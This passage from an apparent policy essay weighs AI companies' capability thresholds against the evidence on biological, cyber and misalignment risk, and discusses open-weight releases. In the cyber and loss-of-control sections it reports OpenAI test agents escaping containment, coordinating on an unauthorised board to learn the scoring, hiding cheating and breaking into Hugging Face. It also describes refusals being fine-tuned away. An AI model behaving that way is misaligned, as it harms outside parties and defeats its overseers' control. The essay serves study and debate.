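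The parameter θ measures how quickly the value of extra wealth falls as people get richer. When θ is above 1, it falls so fast that even unlimited wealth adds only a finite amount to people's wellbeing. When θ is 1 or below, wellbeing can rise without limit, so a rich enough future can outweigh a much larger chance of extinction.

In a small example that shows how much this matters, extinction is worth 0 and life at today's standard of living is worth 5. If consumption grows to c times its present level, life is worth 5 + ln(c) when θ is 1, and 5 + (1 − 1/c) when θ is 2. Society faces a single gamble in which AI either raises consumption or kills everyone, and it should accept if the expected value is above 5. The highest risk of extinction worth taking is then 1 − 5/u, where u is the value of life after consumption rises.

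| If AI succeeds, consumption rises | Highest acceptable risk of extinction, θ = 1 | Highest acceptable risk of extinction, θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 32% | 15% |
| 1,000-fold | 58% | 17% |
| Without limit | Approaches 100% | 17% |

Raising the reward from tenfold to a thousandfold changes one column greatly and the other hardly at all. The percentages depend on the arbitrary choice of 5 as the value of life today. If that value were 20, the ceiling in the right-hand column would fall from 17 per cent to about 5 per cent.

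*The Economics of p(doom)* tests values of θ from 0.7 to 2, a range meant to cover the reasonable estimates in earlier research, and the answer can change within that range. It also cautions that the model uses one number both for how people spread their spending over time and for how willing humanity is to risk extinction. These need not be the same, since someone who is relaxed about saving for retirement may still refuse to risk human extinction.

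Andreessen's hopes for medicine would strengthen the case for speed more than his hopes for wealth would, because ten more healthy years would be worth a lot even to someone already rich, while a tenth car adds little to most people's lives. Even so, extinction would kill people who might have benefited from a cure that came somewhat later.

### Does the doctrine count against a company's own caution?

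The permission in "permissionless innovation" is permission from the state. Thierer's central question is whether inventors must "seek the blessing of public officials" before they develop and release something new. A company that decides to hold back its own model is exercising the freedom that Thierer defends, since it has not asked an official for anything.

He lists voluntary self-regulation among the methods he considers almost always better than commands from above, and he argues that precaution may be far wiser when individuals, families or businesses choose it for themselves. He also encourages companies to build security into their products from the start. On his account, a developer may adopt a safety framework and its rivals may do without one. Clinton's instruction to encourage industry self-regulation is consistent with this view.

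Andreessen's manifesto is less accommodating. He says a campaign has demoralised society for six decades under names that include "trust and safety", "tech ethics" and "risk management". Companies do much of this work by choice, so he objects to caution itself as well as to government. His argument about lives lost to delay also applies whether a company or a government causes the delay.

Critics who accept a company's right to be cautious also object that voluntary precautions tend to become law. Thierer warns against turning every sensible norm or industry practice into a legal requirement. The fear is reasonable because METR hoped from the start that company policies would serve as practice for regulation, and California has since required large developers to have safety frameworks.

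But this is mainly an argument against the later law, since the practice may still be useful even if legislators copy it too rigidly. Abandoning it could also backfire, because Thierer offers self-regulation as an alternative to government rules, and governments have more reason to step in when developers don't regulate themselves.

A developer's private choice can still be a bad one. On Nordhaus's figure, the public bears most of the loss from a needless delay, so a developer might be too cautious. The public would also bear most of the harm from a catastrophe, and a developer under pressure from rivals might not be cautious enough. Customers can correct excessive caution by switching to another company, as should happen under permissionless innovation, but only while some developers make different choices. If every leading developer adopts the same threshold and holds back the same kind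 of model, customers have no alternative, and a voluntary rule can restrict them almost as much as a law.

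## Are the thresholds built on unproven fears?

When Anthropic and OpenAI published their first capability thresholds in 2023, no one was known to have caused a catastrophe with a language model. The thresholds described harms that the companies expected later models to make possible. Critics think this is a serious weakness, because a developer might hold back a useful product to prevent a harm that was never going to happen.

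A critic who makes this objection may mean that the danger isn't real, or that it is real but the company has put its threshold in the wrong place. Evidence on one point doesn't settle the other. For example, even if a future model could substantially help terrorists, a company might set its threshold so low that it restricts models that would barely help them.

### The case against the companies' evidence

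Marc Andreessen dismissed the fears as an "irrational" moral panic (Fortune, 2023), and Yann LeCun thinks the technology people fear does not exist yet. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that critics tell them the work of their company, Mechanize, will destroy the world, but that they can find no standard argument or single text to answer. One reader objected that the three were wrong to accept only empirical evidence.

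This scepticism also reached the White House. A draft executive order that leaked in late 2025 called AI's potential for catastrophe a "purely speculative suspicion", according to Dean Ball in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* (2026). Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the same administration, calls its dismissive attitude a mistake and regrets not opposing it more forcefully from the inside.

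Critics also distrust the people who assess the danger. A company writes its own threat model, which describes how an ability could lead to severe harm, and also decides whether its product has reached the threshold. It may exaggerate the danger because a model too dangerous to release sounds impressive, or understate it because safeguards cost money. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* (2026) describes another suspicion, that AI companies call for a slowdown to relieve the enormous cost of competing with each other.

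Precautionary classifications make the problem worse. Anthropic turned on its third-level safeguards in 2025, and OpenAI announced in August 2026 that its Astra model might be Critical, because neither company could rule out the danger. But failing to prove a model safe is not evidence that it is dangerous. No developer can rule out every way of misusing a capable model, so a company could use this standard to justify restricting almost anything.

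The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a more careful version of the argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call a risk speculative if nobody knows whether the true risk is zero and further research could find out. For example, in early 2025 astronomers put the chance that the asteroid YR4 would hit the earth in 2032 at about 2 per cent, and further measurements then resolved the uncertainty. Nuclear war is not speculative in this sense, because more observation is unlikely to tell us whether it will happen in the next decade.

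Narayanan and Kapoor classify catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI causes disaster by acting against its developer's or user's intentions, as speculative. They also argue that nobody can reliably estimate the probability of AI risks. An insurer can count past car crashes and a poker player can calculate the odds of a hand, but there are no comparable past cases or precise models for an AI catastrophe.

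A speculative risk may still deserve attention. Astronomers were right to track the asteroid YR4, even though it might have turned out to be harmless. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to the essay, argues against putting speculative risks in a separate category and giving them low priority. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves want governments to fund more research into AI's risks. A capability threshold can serve a similar purpose if the company tests for the ability and accepts the result. Their argument is stronger against a company that imposes burdensome restrictions and never tries to find out whether it needed them.

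### Who checks the threat models?

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2026) from the organisation SaferAI tried to measure how much outside checking the companies promise. They scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scored 0 per cent on a criterion it did not mention, 50 per cent if it described a structured approach with important gaps, and 100 per cent if it met the highest possible standard. One or two researchers did the initial scoring, and two more reviewed it for consistency.

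One criterion was whether independent experts review a company's risk models and are accountable for their opinions. Anthropic, xAI and the Abu Dhabi company G42 scored 50 per cent. OpenAI, Meta and Amazon scored 25 per cent, and Microsoft scored 10 per cent. The other five, including Google DeepMind and Nvidia, scored zero. Even Anthropic's 50 per cent was generous, because it was based on a passage about security audits. Its policy did not promise that outsiders would validate the threat models for its main risk domains, such as biological weapons.

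These scores cover only what the documents say, and a company may consult experts without promising to. Stelling and colleagues also acknowledge that reasonable people could score the same passage differently and that SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework. They scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which the company has since replaced.

The scores support the complaint that companies mostly approve their own threat models. They don't show that the companies exaggerate the risks, because an unchecked threat model can understate risks as well as overstate them. Stelling and colleagues warn that a company could score well for having thresholds even if it set them too high to catch a dangerous model before release.

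Companies also differ in how much of their reasoning they publish. Meta describes specific scenarios for each catastrophe it wants to prevent, and xAI breaks down making a biological or chemical weapon into five steps. Some critics want companies to leave out poorly supported dangers, and Cohere, which mainly serves businesses, already does. It omits nuclear weapons and self-replicating AI because it considers the research on them immature. None of the twelve companies publishes estimates of how likely its threat scenarios are.

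### Do language models help novices make biological weapons?

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the risk of biological weapons is real, but they say it is no more an AI risk than an internet risk, because the information is already online. Researchers could test this by checking whether novices with a language model do better than novices with only a search engine.

Anthropic ran an early experiment in 2024 with basic biology procedures and found no evidence that Claude helped. In a later experiment, participants had up to two days to write a hypothetical plan for acquiring biological weapons. Those using Claude 4 models without the usual protections, particularly Claude Opus 4, scored higher and made fewer important errors than those with only the internet, according to Último Segundo's *Anthropic bloqueia tentativas de criar armas biológicas com IA* (2026). Anthropic then activated its third-level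 safeguards for Opus 4. OpenAI similarly treated its ChatGPT agent as High capability in biology in July 2025, without definitive evidence that the model had reached that threshold.

A written plan doesn't show that its author could carry it out, so in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested people in a laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly gave 77 of them access to language models and the internet, and the other 76 access to only the internet. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, both groups worked on tasks that modelled building a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. Staff gave them safety training but no instructions for the experiments.

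The language-model group could use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Opus 4, with the safety classifiers turned off. The trial therefore tested the model that had led Anthropic to tighten its safeguards a few weeks earlier.

Only four people in the language-model group (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five (6.6 per cent) in the internet group. The models seemed to help more with individual steps. In cell culture, 68.8 per cent of the language-model group succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the internet group, though this difference was just short of statistical significance. The language-model group also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 intermediate stages tracked.

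After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all the tasks. They estimated that a language model makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. Under their statistical model, there was a 95 per cent probability that the true figure lay between 0.74 and 2.62. The language models might therefore have made novices somewhat less successful, or more than doubled their chances.

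The trial was too small to establish whether the models gave novices useful help. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the language-model group to complete the core sequence. Because so few did, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result is good evidence that these models did not turn most novices into competent virologists, but much weaker evidence that they gave no useful help. Hong and colleagues warn against using it to estimate the worst that the most advanced models could do.

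The trial's funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by leading developers, and Sentinel Bio, which funds work on biological risks. Each had a representative on the advisory board, but neither had authority over the design. The main result favoured the sceptics, so there is little sign that the funders swayed it towards the answer they might have wanted.

### Would newer models change the result?

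One explanation for the low success rates is that laboratory work requires tacit knowledge, the practical skill people learn by doing. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because a video can show how to handle the equipment. If practical skill is the main obstacle, models that give better written advice may not help much.

The other explanation is that the models gave bad advice. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, report an analysis of the participants' conversations by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and RAND. The mid-2025 models often gave incorrect advice, such as recommending the wrong materials, and models from 2026 were more accurate. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, argue that inexperience is also a weak barrier to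 biological misuse, because the simplest kinds require only basic laboratory skills. The trial gives this argument some support, since more than half of the internet group learned to culture cells, a task that experts had expected novices to find hard.

The newer models' accuracy is a reason to repeat the trial, but it can't substitute for new trial results. In 2025, models were already outperforming experts on some written biology tests, but those scores were a poor guide to how much the models would help a novice at the bench. In *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (2026), Stephen Turner, a data scientist who has worked in and around biodefence for about 15 years, examines the gap between what such evaluations measure and real-world risk.

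There is evidence that terrorists want weapons of mass destruction and that some of them use AI. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, killed 13 people with nerve gas in Tokyo in 1995. In July 2026, University of Cambridge researchers revealed that Boko Haram militants had used several AI tools, including to design explosive devices, according to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026). But explosives fall far short of the harms the frameworks cover. There is no public evidence that an AI agent has started a biological weapons project by itself, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1*.

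The concern behind the threshold is easier to defend than where the threshold is set. Neither Anthropic's "significantly help" nor OpenAI's "meaningful" help is tied to a specific increase in success, so even a much larger trial could not show whether a model had crossed the threshold.

The answer should also depend on how often novices succeed without AI. If they succeed once in 10,000 attempts, making them 1.4 times as likely to succeed adds less than one success per 10,000 attempts. If they succeed once in ten attempts, it adds 400. A useful threshold would state the baseline and the increase the company considers unacceptable.

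### How real is the danger from cyber attack?

The evidence is stronger for cyberattacks, because researchers can let a model attempt the whole attack without endangering anyone. Britain's AI Security Institute uses a simulated network that takes 32 steps to compromise. In April 2026 it reported that a model had completed the attack in 3 of 10 runs, and in May the figure was 6 of 10.

The increase may be due to chance. With so few runs, a gap at least this large, in either direction, would appear about a quarter of the time if the true success rate had stayed at around 45 per cent. Even three successes matter, though, because an attacker can try again. At a success rate of 30 per cent, five independent attempts would give an 83 per cent chance of at least one success, assuming that nobody notices the failures and blocks the rest. A simulated network may also be easier to attack than a real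 one with staff watching for intruders.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment during a test of their hacking ability and broke into the systems of a real company, Hugging Face. METR investigated and reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. They had coordinated through an unauthorised message board, and their main aim seemed to be learning how the test was scored.

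The Breakthrough Journal essay, whose two writers say they have no special expertise in AI, argues that there is little evidence the agents acted of their own volition. According to the essay, OpenAI's training had rewarded cheating when nobody caught it, and so had also rewarded hiding it. OpenAI then gave the agents impossible tasks and huge computing budgets in a poorly secured environment, after deliberately turning off safeguards it uses in its commercial products. On this account, the agents applied tactics they had learned in training, many of them familiar from human hackers.

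This is a plausible explanation of the agents' behaviour, but it doesn't mean the danger is imaginary. A cyber threshold concerns what a model can do, and a program can break into a company's systems without having a will. Poor containment also helps explain how the agents reached the internet, but they still had to be able to carry out the attack. The incident is weaker evidence about ordinary customers' use of AI, because commercial models run with more safeguards.

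The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), a later essay by Kapoor and Narayanan, makes a better case against alarm. Automated tools that anyone can download have been finding software flaws faster than any human for years. Defenders gained a lot from these tools because they know their own systems better than attackers do. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the internet's early years were painful, with 15-year-olds taking down leading websites, and they expect AI to put schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk. They also accept that restricting access to advanced models might help in the short run. They agree with the companies that the danger exists, but disagree mainly about how to respond.

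It is hard to argue that OpenAI set its Critical cyber threshold too low. The company had not classified any model as Critical when its agents broke into Hugging Face, and one intrusion may not meet the Critical definition. Still, a definition that leaves out a successful attack on a real company might be too demanding. Anthropic's policy, one of the leading frameworks, has no cyber threshold, even though the evidence of danger is strongest in that area.

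### Could people lose control of AI?

Researchers have measured some of the behaviour that would worry them in a more powerful AI. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have shown some deception. When OpenAI reused tasks from the Hugging Face test, GPT-5.6 Sol without its safeguards often tried to attack the surrounding security systems, but the more capable Astra never did. A more capable model is therefore not necessarily more likely to misbehave in a given test.

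Extrapolating from these incidents to an AI that people cannot stop assumes that a model would keep pursuing a harmful goal outside the test, avoid detection and overcome other organisations' defences. None of the tests covers that whole sequence.

Narayanan and Kapoor think ordinary business practice would catch a misbehaving system early. A company wouldn't let a system make important decisions until it had performed reliably in less important work. If a robot told to fetch paperclips quickly ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would turn it off and redesign it. They regard deception as an engineering problem that developers can address with better tests, more tools for examining a model's internals and several layers of defence.

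The Hugging Face incident exposes a gap in this argument. OpenAI was still testing the agents and had not put them in charge of anything important, but they harmed an outside company. Gradual adoption offers little protection against a system that escapes during a test. Better containment would have helped, and Narayanan and Kapoor would probably agree. OpenAI's framework includes security during development for this reason.

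Breakthrough Journal objects instead that misalignment is an incoherent idea. People call a model misaligned both when it follows an instruction to make a weapon and when it ignores instructions and hacks a website to find an answer. The definition Narayanan and Kapoor use avoids some of this confusion. Under it, a model that obeys a terrorist is being misused, while one that breaks into a company nobody asked it to attack is misaligned. The definition still leaves open what a model should do when its developer and user want different things.

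The frameworks are also less developed on misalignment. Google DeepMind calls its misalignment thresholds exploratory and has not said how much of this risk it would accept. Stelling and colleagues gave the twelve companies a median score of 6 per cent for their plans to show that a model with dangerous abilities would not cause harm by itself.

### What would automated AI research look like?

Anthropic and OpenAI also have thresholds for AI that takes over much of their own research. They worry that such a system could speed up AI progress so much that safeguards would fall behind. Companies can measure how well a model writes code or how much faster it completes a task, but they need several more assumptions to conclude that AI progress overall would speed up.

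If writing code takes half of a research team's time and AI makes it ten times faster, a 100-day project would take 55 days, with 5 spent on coding and 50 on everything else. Research would move only about 1.8 times as fast. It would reach double speed, the pace in Anthropic's threshold, only if AI eliminated the coding time altogether or also sped up the other 50 days of work.

Anthropic's July rewording allows for this by looking at overall progress, but that isn't simple to measure either. A company must decide how to compare one year's advances with another's and how much of the change came from AI. The speed limits are also disputed, as the AI Futures Project rejects the view that AI progress has strict ones.

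Companies can measure the share of today's research tasks that a model performs, but a runaway acceleration is still a forecast. The threshold is easier to defend than the forecast because it refers to a change in speed that companies could observe as it happened. They risk recognising it late, though, because OpenAI's version requires faster progress sustained over several months.

### When is "we can't rule it out" enough?

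Kapoor and Narayanan argue that restricting an activity before there is clear evidence of harm requires a stronger justification, particularly when less restrictive measures could address the danger. They are writing about governments, but the principle is also useful for judging a company's safeguards.

The break-even rule for delays applies to other safeguards too. If a filter on dangerous questions costs a twentieth as much as a delay and prevents the same harm, the harm needs to be only a twentieth as likely to justify the filter. As Narayanan and Kapoor point out, nobody can calculate these probabilities precisely. But a company needs less evidence to justify a cheap safeguard than an expensive one.

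Anthropic's biology filters were reasonable on this basis, even though the later laboratory trial found that AI helped novices little. Anthropic's experiment with written plans had given it some reason for concern, and it could still release Opus 4 with the filters in place. The same evidence would have been a poor reason to stop developing AI.

However, a filter that blocks a weapon-maker may also block a vaccine researcher. Dawn Bloxwich, whose team investigates suspicious activity at Google DeepMind, told The Irish Times that the information needed for a biological weapon is also used to create an antidote or a vaccine. Anthropic stopped several scientists this year from using its models in research that might have contributed to biological weapons, according to Último Segundo.

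A company that acts because it can't rule out a danger should also say what evidence would change its mind. Anthropic instead promises to keep its current weapons safeguards or adopt stronger ones. This makes sense while each new model is more capable than the last, but it means the company would not relax those safeguards even after a large, reassuring trial of an older model.

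## Would capability thresholds stop the release of open-weight models?

Anthropic's biology filters work because its customers use Claude over the internet, without access to its weights. A developer that publishes its weights can't rely on a filter, because anyone can run the model on their own computers without it. Anthropic added a filter when it was unsure whether a model had crossed a capability threshold, but the same uncertainty could stop an open-weight developer from releasing its model at all.

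That is why advocates of open models treat such thresholds as a ban, whether or not their authors had open models in mind.

### What a developer gives up with the weights

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026) identifies the safeguards in an existing framework for advanced AI that depend on the developer staying in control. Concordia AI, which specialises in AI safety, wrote it jointly with Z.AI, the Chinese developer formerly called Zhipu, which publishes the weights of its GLM models.

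For models of moderate risk, the existing framework relied on checking users' identities, filtering the model's inputs and outputs, and overseeing where customers use it. These measures work only while users have to go through the developer. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the developer also can no longer cut off a criminal's access or withdraw a faulty version. A developer that keeps its weights private can still publish them later.

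A model's weights include the refusals its developer trained into it, but fine-tuning (training a finished model further on chosen examples) can remove them. According to Tse and colleagues, a small number of harmful examples is enough, and an attacker can get the model to write them. Only one group needs the skill to do this, because it can then post the altered model for everyone else to download. Most people still can't run the largest models, which need expensive computers.

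Tse and colleagues conclude that capability thresholds may need to be lower for open models. A developer that runs its own model can use filters and monitoring to reduce some of the danger, so it can allow the model to be more capable. The same capability is riskier without those protections, so a lower threshold for open models isn't prejudice against openness, but it does mean that open developers would reach the limit first.

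### What the companies' policies say

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contains nothing about open-weight models. For models that could help people with basic training make known weapons, Anthropic recommends that every frontier developer make a strong argument that neither use of its products nor theft of its weights would make individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. This wording doesn't literally cover publishing the weights, but it would make no sense to guard weights against thieves and then give them to everyone. A developer that publishes its weights could therefore follow the recommendation only by showing that its model was safe for anyone to have.

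When Meta published its first framework in February 2025, it was giving away its Llama models and called open-sourcing AI "not optional; it is essential", according to TechRadar's *Meta reveals what kinds of AI even it would think too risky*. But Meta (2025) also promised not to release a model rated High, meaning one that gives significant help towards a catastrophe, until it had reduced the risk to moderate. The Center for AI Policy, a campaign group, welcomed this as a concession that some models may be too dangerous to release.

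Meta's rule also covered closed releases, but it restricted open ones much more. Meta's examples of ways to reduce risk were fine-tuning, filters against misuse, blocking users by location or sanctions list, and staged release. The filters and blocking work only on a hosted model. Staged release only postpones publication, and other people can reverse the fine-tuning. Meta nevertheless said in the same document that it intended to keep releasing models openly. This plan was compatible with the rule because Meta did not think its models had reached the dangerous levels yet.

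Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which succeeded an earlier framework, lists open release among the ways the company may deploy a model. Meta rates a model's risk before adding safeguards, then assesses how much risk remains in the setting where it plans to offer the model. If it later opens a closed model, it promises to update its published safety report. Meta says the same standards apply to open and closed releases, but a hosted model can meet them with safeguards that an open model can't use.

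Tse and colleagues suggest a compromise for models in the middle of their scale. The developer can give vetted researchers access first, or host the model while it decides whether to publish the weights. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 this way. It had security partners test the model under controlled conditions, then gave other users access through its own service, and published the weights after finishing its safety evaluations. Such a delay is useful if defenders can use the time to fix software flaws, but it is less useful against biological weapons, because nobody can prepare for an engineered virus in a few weeks.

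### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

In August 2025, OpenAI showed that a developer can apply a capability threshold to an open-weight model and still release it. Before the company released its two gpt-oss models, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to make the larger one as dangerous as they could, as they describe in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). Other developers had been reporting how often their released models refused unsafe requests, which is a poor measure of what an attacker could do after modifying one.

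Wallace and colleagues assumed that the attacker had machine-learning expertise and a seven-figure computing budget but could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They altered gpt-oss with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earns a reward. Rewarding gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests reduced refusals to nearly zero while preserving its general ability.

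To make the model better at biology, they trained it to research questions with a web browser. They also gave it specialist data, including laboratory protocols containing mistakes that another model had inserted for it to find. To make it better at hacking, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, which are security puzzles solved by recovering a hidden piece of text.

OpenAI researchers compared the altered gpt-oss with o3, a model the company had judged to be below its High threshold. The altered model beat o3 by one point on one of four internal biology tests and did worse on the other three. On tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, the two were about equal on average. Training gpt-oss for hacking made little difference. It still scored below o3, and without hints both models failed every task in a set of simulated networks. These findings contributed to OpenAI's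 decision to release gpt-oss.

That decision depends on where High begins, which OpenAI has not fully explained. METR (2025) reviewed the method under a nondisclosure agreement and made 17 recommendations, nine of which OpenAI said it had adopted. METR pointed out that o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests. Much of the case for placing these models below High therefore rested on the fourth, ProtocolQA, which tests only whether a model can find errors in laboratory protocols. OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not disclose them or its reasoning.

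The test may also have underestimated what attackers could do. Wallace and colleagues used fairly small training datasets and simple tools, and did not try restoring the hazardous documents that OpenAI had removed from the model's original training data. OpenAI also did not ask METR to consider better-resourced groups, such as a biology start-up that retrains the model heavily and publishes the result. Even so, attacking a model before publishing it is much more informative than counting its refusals, and the threshold did not stop this release.

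### Could a frontier model of 2026 pass?

OpenAI could publish gpt-oss because the model was weaker than the company's best products, such as ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI was already treating as High in biology. Astra, which is Critical in cyber attack, would fail the same test even without harmful fine-tuning.

Most of the safeguards that let OpenAI sell Astra depend on controlling access to it. An attacker with the weights could train away the refusals and would bypass the filters and account monitoring. Under its own rules, OpenAI could hardly publish Astra's weights unless a rival had already released a comparably dangerous model without such safeguards.

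Weaker open models can still pass, but perhaps not for long. Wallace and colleagues warned that even small models might reach the High threshold if AI kept improving at a similar pace. Most models that people want to use will eventually exceed a fixed threshold if progress continues. Tse and colleagues would let the threshold depend partly on society's defences. For example, if DNA manufacturers checked every order for dangerous sequences, a model's advice would be less likely to lead to a weapon, and developers could set the threshold higher.

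A cautiously set threshold also hurts open developers more than closed ones. An open developer's nearest equivalent to Anthropic's precautionary filter is to withhold the weights, which is a much bigger loss and so needs better evidence to justify it.

### When similar weights are already public

In 2024 Sayash Kapoor and other researchers proposed judging open models by their marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond what people can already do with existing models and other tools. This test can give the opposite answer to a fixed threshold. Suppose a new model would give a novice an 11 per cent chance of completing some dangerous task. Publishing its weights adds 9 percentage points if the best alternative gives a 2 per cent chance, but only 1 point if someone has already published a model that gives a 10 per cent chance.

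OpenAI gave the comparison with existing open models more weight for gpt-oss than for earlier releases, because it could do so little to control the model after release. Wallace and colleagues found that on most biology tests, another open model already scored at or near the level of the unaltered gpt-oss. They fine-tuned gpt-oss for harm but not the rival models, so their comparison probably exaggerated how much the fine-tuned gpt-oss added to what open models could already do.

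Meta's first framework, like OpenAI's, covered only new harms. It classed a model as Critical only if the model would "uniquely enable" a dangerous scenario, so a model could not be Critical if a rival had already published an equally capable one. In its second framework, Meta asks whether a model would "substantially contribute" to such a scenario, which is a stricter test because more than one model can meet it.

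Marginal risk is a sensible test for a single release, but small increases can add up to a large one over a series of releases. In the example above, ten developers could each add one percentage point, and each could honestly call its contribution small, yet together they would raise the novice's chance from 10 to 20 per cent. Wallace et al. and Tse et al. both warn about this problem. The simplest remedy is to keep an absolute limit as well.

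The answer also depends on whether open models are compared with closed models that have their safeguards or with ones that don't. Wallace and colleagues used a version of o3 that did not refuse requests, to represent what an attacker could get by jailbreaking it. This is reasonable when jailbreaks are easy. But Astra withstood most of the cyber jailbreaks in OpenAI's test, so many attackers would get much less from it than its full ability. Publishing the weights of an equally capable model would then add a lot of risk, even though Astra is already on sale. The argument that an open model adds little risk therefore weakens as closed models become harder to misuse.

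Even if Anthropic thinks AI is creating a high level of risk across the industry, it may go ahead partly because its own models add little to that risk. It must then publish an analysis of its competitors and explain how the comparison affected its decision. Developers of open-weight models could reasonably ask for the same option if they meet the same disclosure requirements.

### Safeguards that are hard to remove

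Open developers would have a better answer if they could build a safeguard that attackers could not easily undo. The most promising method is to filter dangerous material out of the pretraining data, the text a language model first learns from. If the model never learns how to make a weapon, an attacker can't recover that knowledge just by training away its refusals.

Kyle O'Brien and colleagues tried this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), using models with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of text related to biological threats. They were more than ten times as resistant as models with safeguards added after the initial training.

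The improvement is large, but a serious attacker could still keep fine-tuning. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six calculations per parameter per token, so fine-tuning one of these models on 300 million tokens takes roughly 1.2 × 10¹⁹ calculations. A single high-end AI chip could do that within a day. Collecting enough suitable text might be harder, and a larger model would take more computing.

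Filtering also can't stop a model from using dangerous information that someone gives it later, for instance through a web search. Tse and colleagues point out that researchers also don't know exactly which text leads to which ability. When OpenAI trained gpt-oss, it cut several biology datasets roughly in half, yet the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a similar model trained without this cut. Halving a dataset is much milder than removing the dangerous parts altogether, so this doesn't contradict O'Brien's result.

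Researchers have since tried stricter filtering on models that learn patterns in proteins. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that removing viral proteins from the training data made models worse at modelling those proteins but not others, and that the effect was stronger in larger models. Methods that make a trained model forget information have had less durable effects. Tse and colleagues describe attacks that reversed the effects of leading methods by fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples.

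Filtering training data looks less promising against cyber attacks, the danger with the best evidence. Wallace and colleagues found that most of gpt-oss's hacking failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly and misusing tools. If hacking ability comes from general competence, a developer can't filter it out without making the model worse at ordinary programming. For now, a strict cyber threshold probably does rule out the open release of models that exceed it.

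### Other reasons to keep a model closed

Companies also keep weights private for reasons that have little to do with safety thresholds. Meta launched Muse Spark as a proprietary model in April 2026, a break from its Llama releases, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026). In *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), Meta judged the model to be within safe margins "given its deployment context", which was Meta's own apps and a private preview for selected users. Meta did not claim that publishing the weights would have been too dangerous. *Life After Llama* suggests a commercial motive, since Meta was positioning itself to compete with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for business customers.

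Four months later, Meta published the weights of a less powerful model, Muse Glimmer, and promised to release those of Muse Spark 1.2 within a few weeks, as Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) reported. Fortune (2026) described Muse Spark 1.2 as Meta's most advanced model on the market. Meta evidently did not expect its thresholds to prevent the release.

Companies also worry that rivals will copy their models through distillation, which means training a new model on the answers of an existing one. OpenAI and Anthropic have lobbied the American government for help against rivals who do this on a large scale. A rival can distil a hosted model without its weights, but the owner can close the accounts it catches doing so. The owner loses that control once it publishes the weights.

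The American government may also restrict open models, regardless of companies' frameworks. In July 2026 the Trump administration was reportedly considering a ban on Chinese open models, to prevent a crippling cyber incident and preserve America's lead. The concern had grown after Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, released Kimi K3, an open model that rivalled the best American ones (Forlini, 2026, *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also raised the possibility of sanctions for stolen intellectual property. He said officials had found watermarks from American language models in Chinese systems (Tom's Hardware, 2026, *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*).

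On 24 July, Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft, Hugging Face and others published a letter against "premature restrictions on downloadable AI models". According to Forlini, OpenAI was missing from the first list of signatories but appeared on a longer one that Microsoft posted. She doubted that the signatories were acting only on principle. Nvidia can sell chips to anyone who runs an open model, and Replit, which signed the letter and builds its products on other companies' models, can cut its costs by using open ones.

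Anthropic did not sign the letter, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also opposed a ban, calling it protectionist and ineffective. He preferred limiting chip exports to China, preventing Chinese companies from distilling American models, and testing all models more strictly, whether open or closed. He also disputed the letter's claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers.

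Unlike a capability threshold, a ban on Chinese models would apply regardless of what a model can do. It could block a harmless Chinese model and allow a dangerous American one, and it would not remove the copies of Kimi K3 that people had already downloaded. Amodei's stricter tests are closer to what advocates of open models fear from thresholds. If governments made passing such tests a condition of release, they could stop even developers that had never adopted a safety framework from releasing open models.

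## Are open models safer than models kept behind company controls?

Many advocates of open models think that publishing a model's weights makes the public safer, and that a developer creates a danger by keeping a powerful model to itself.

### Howard's case against gatekeepers

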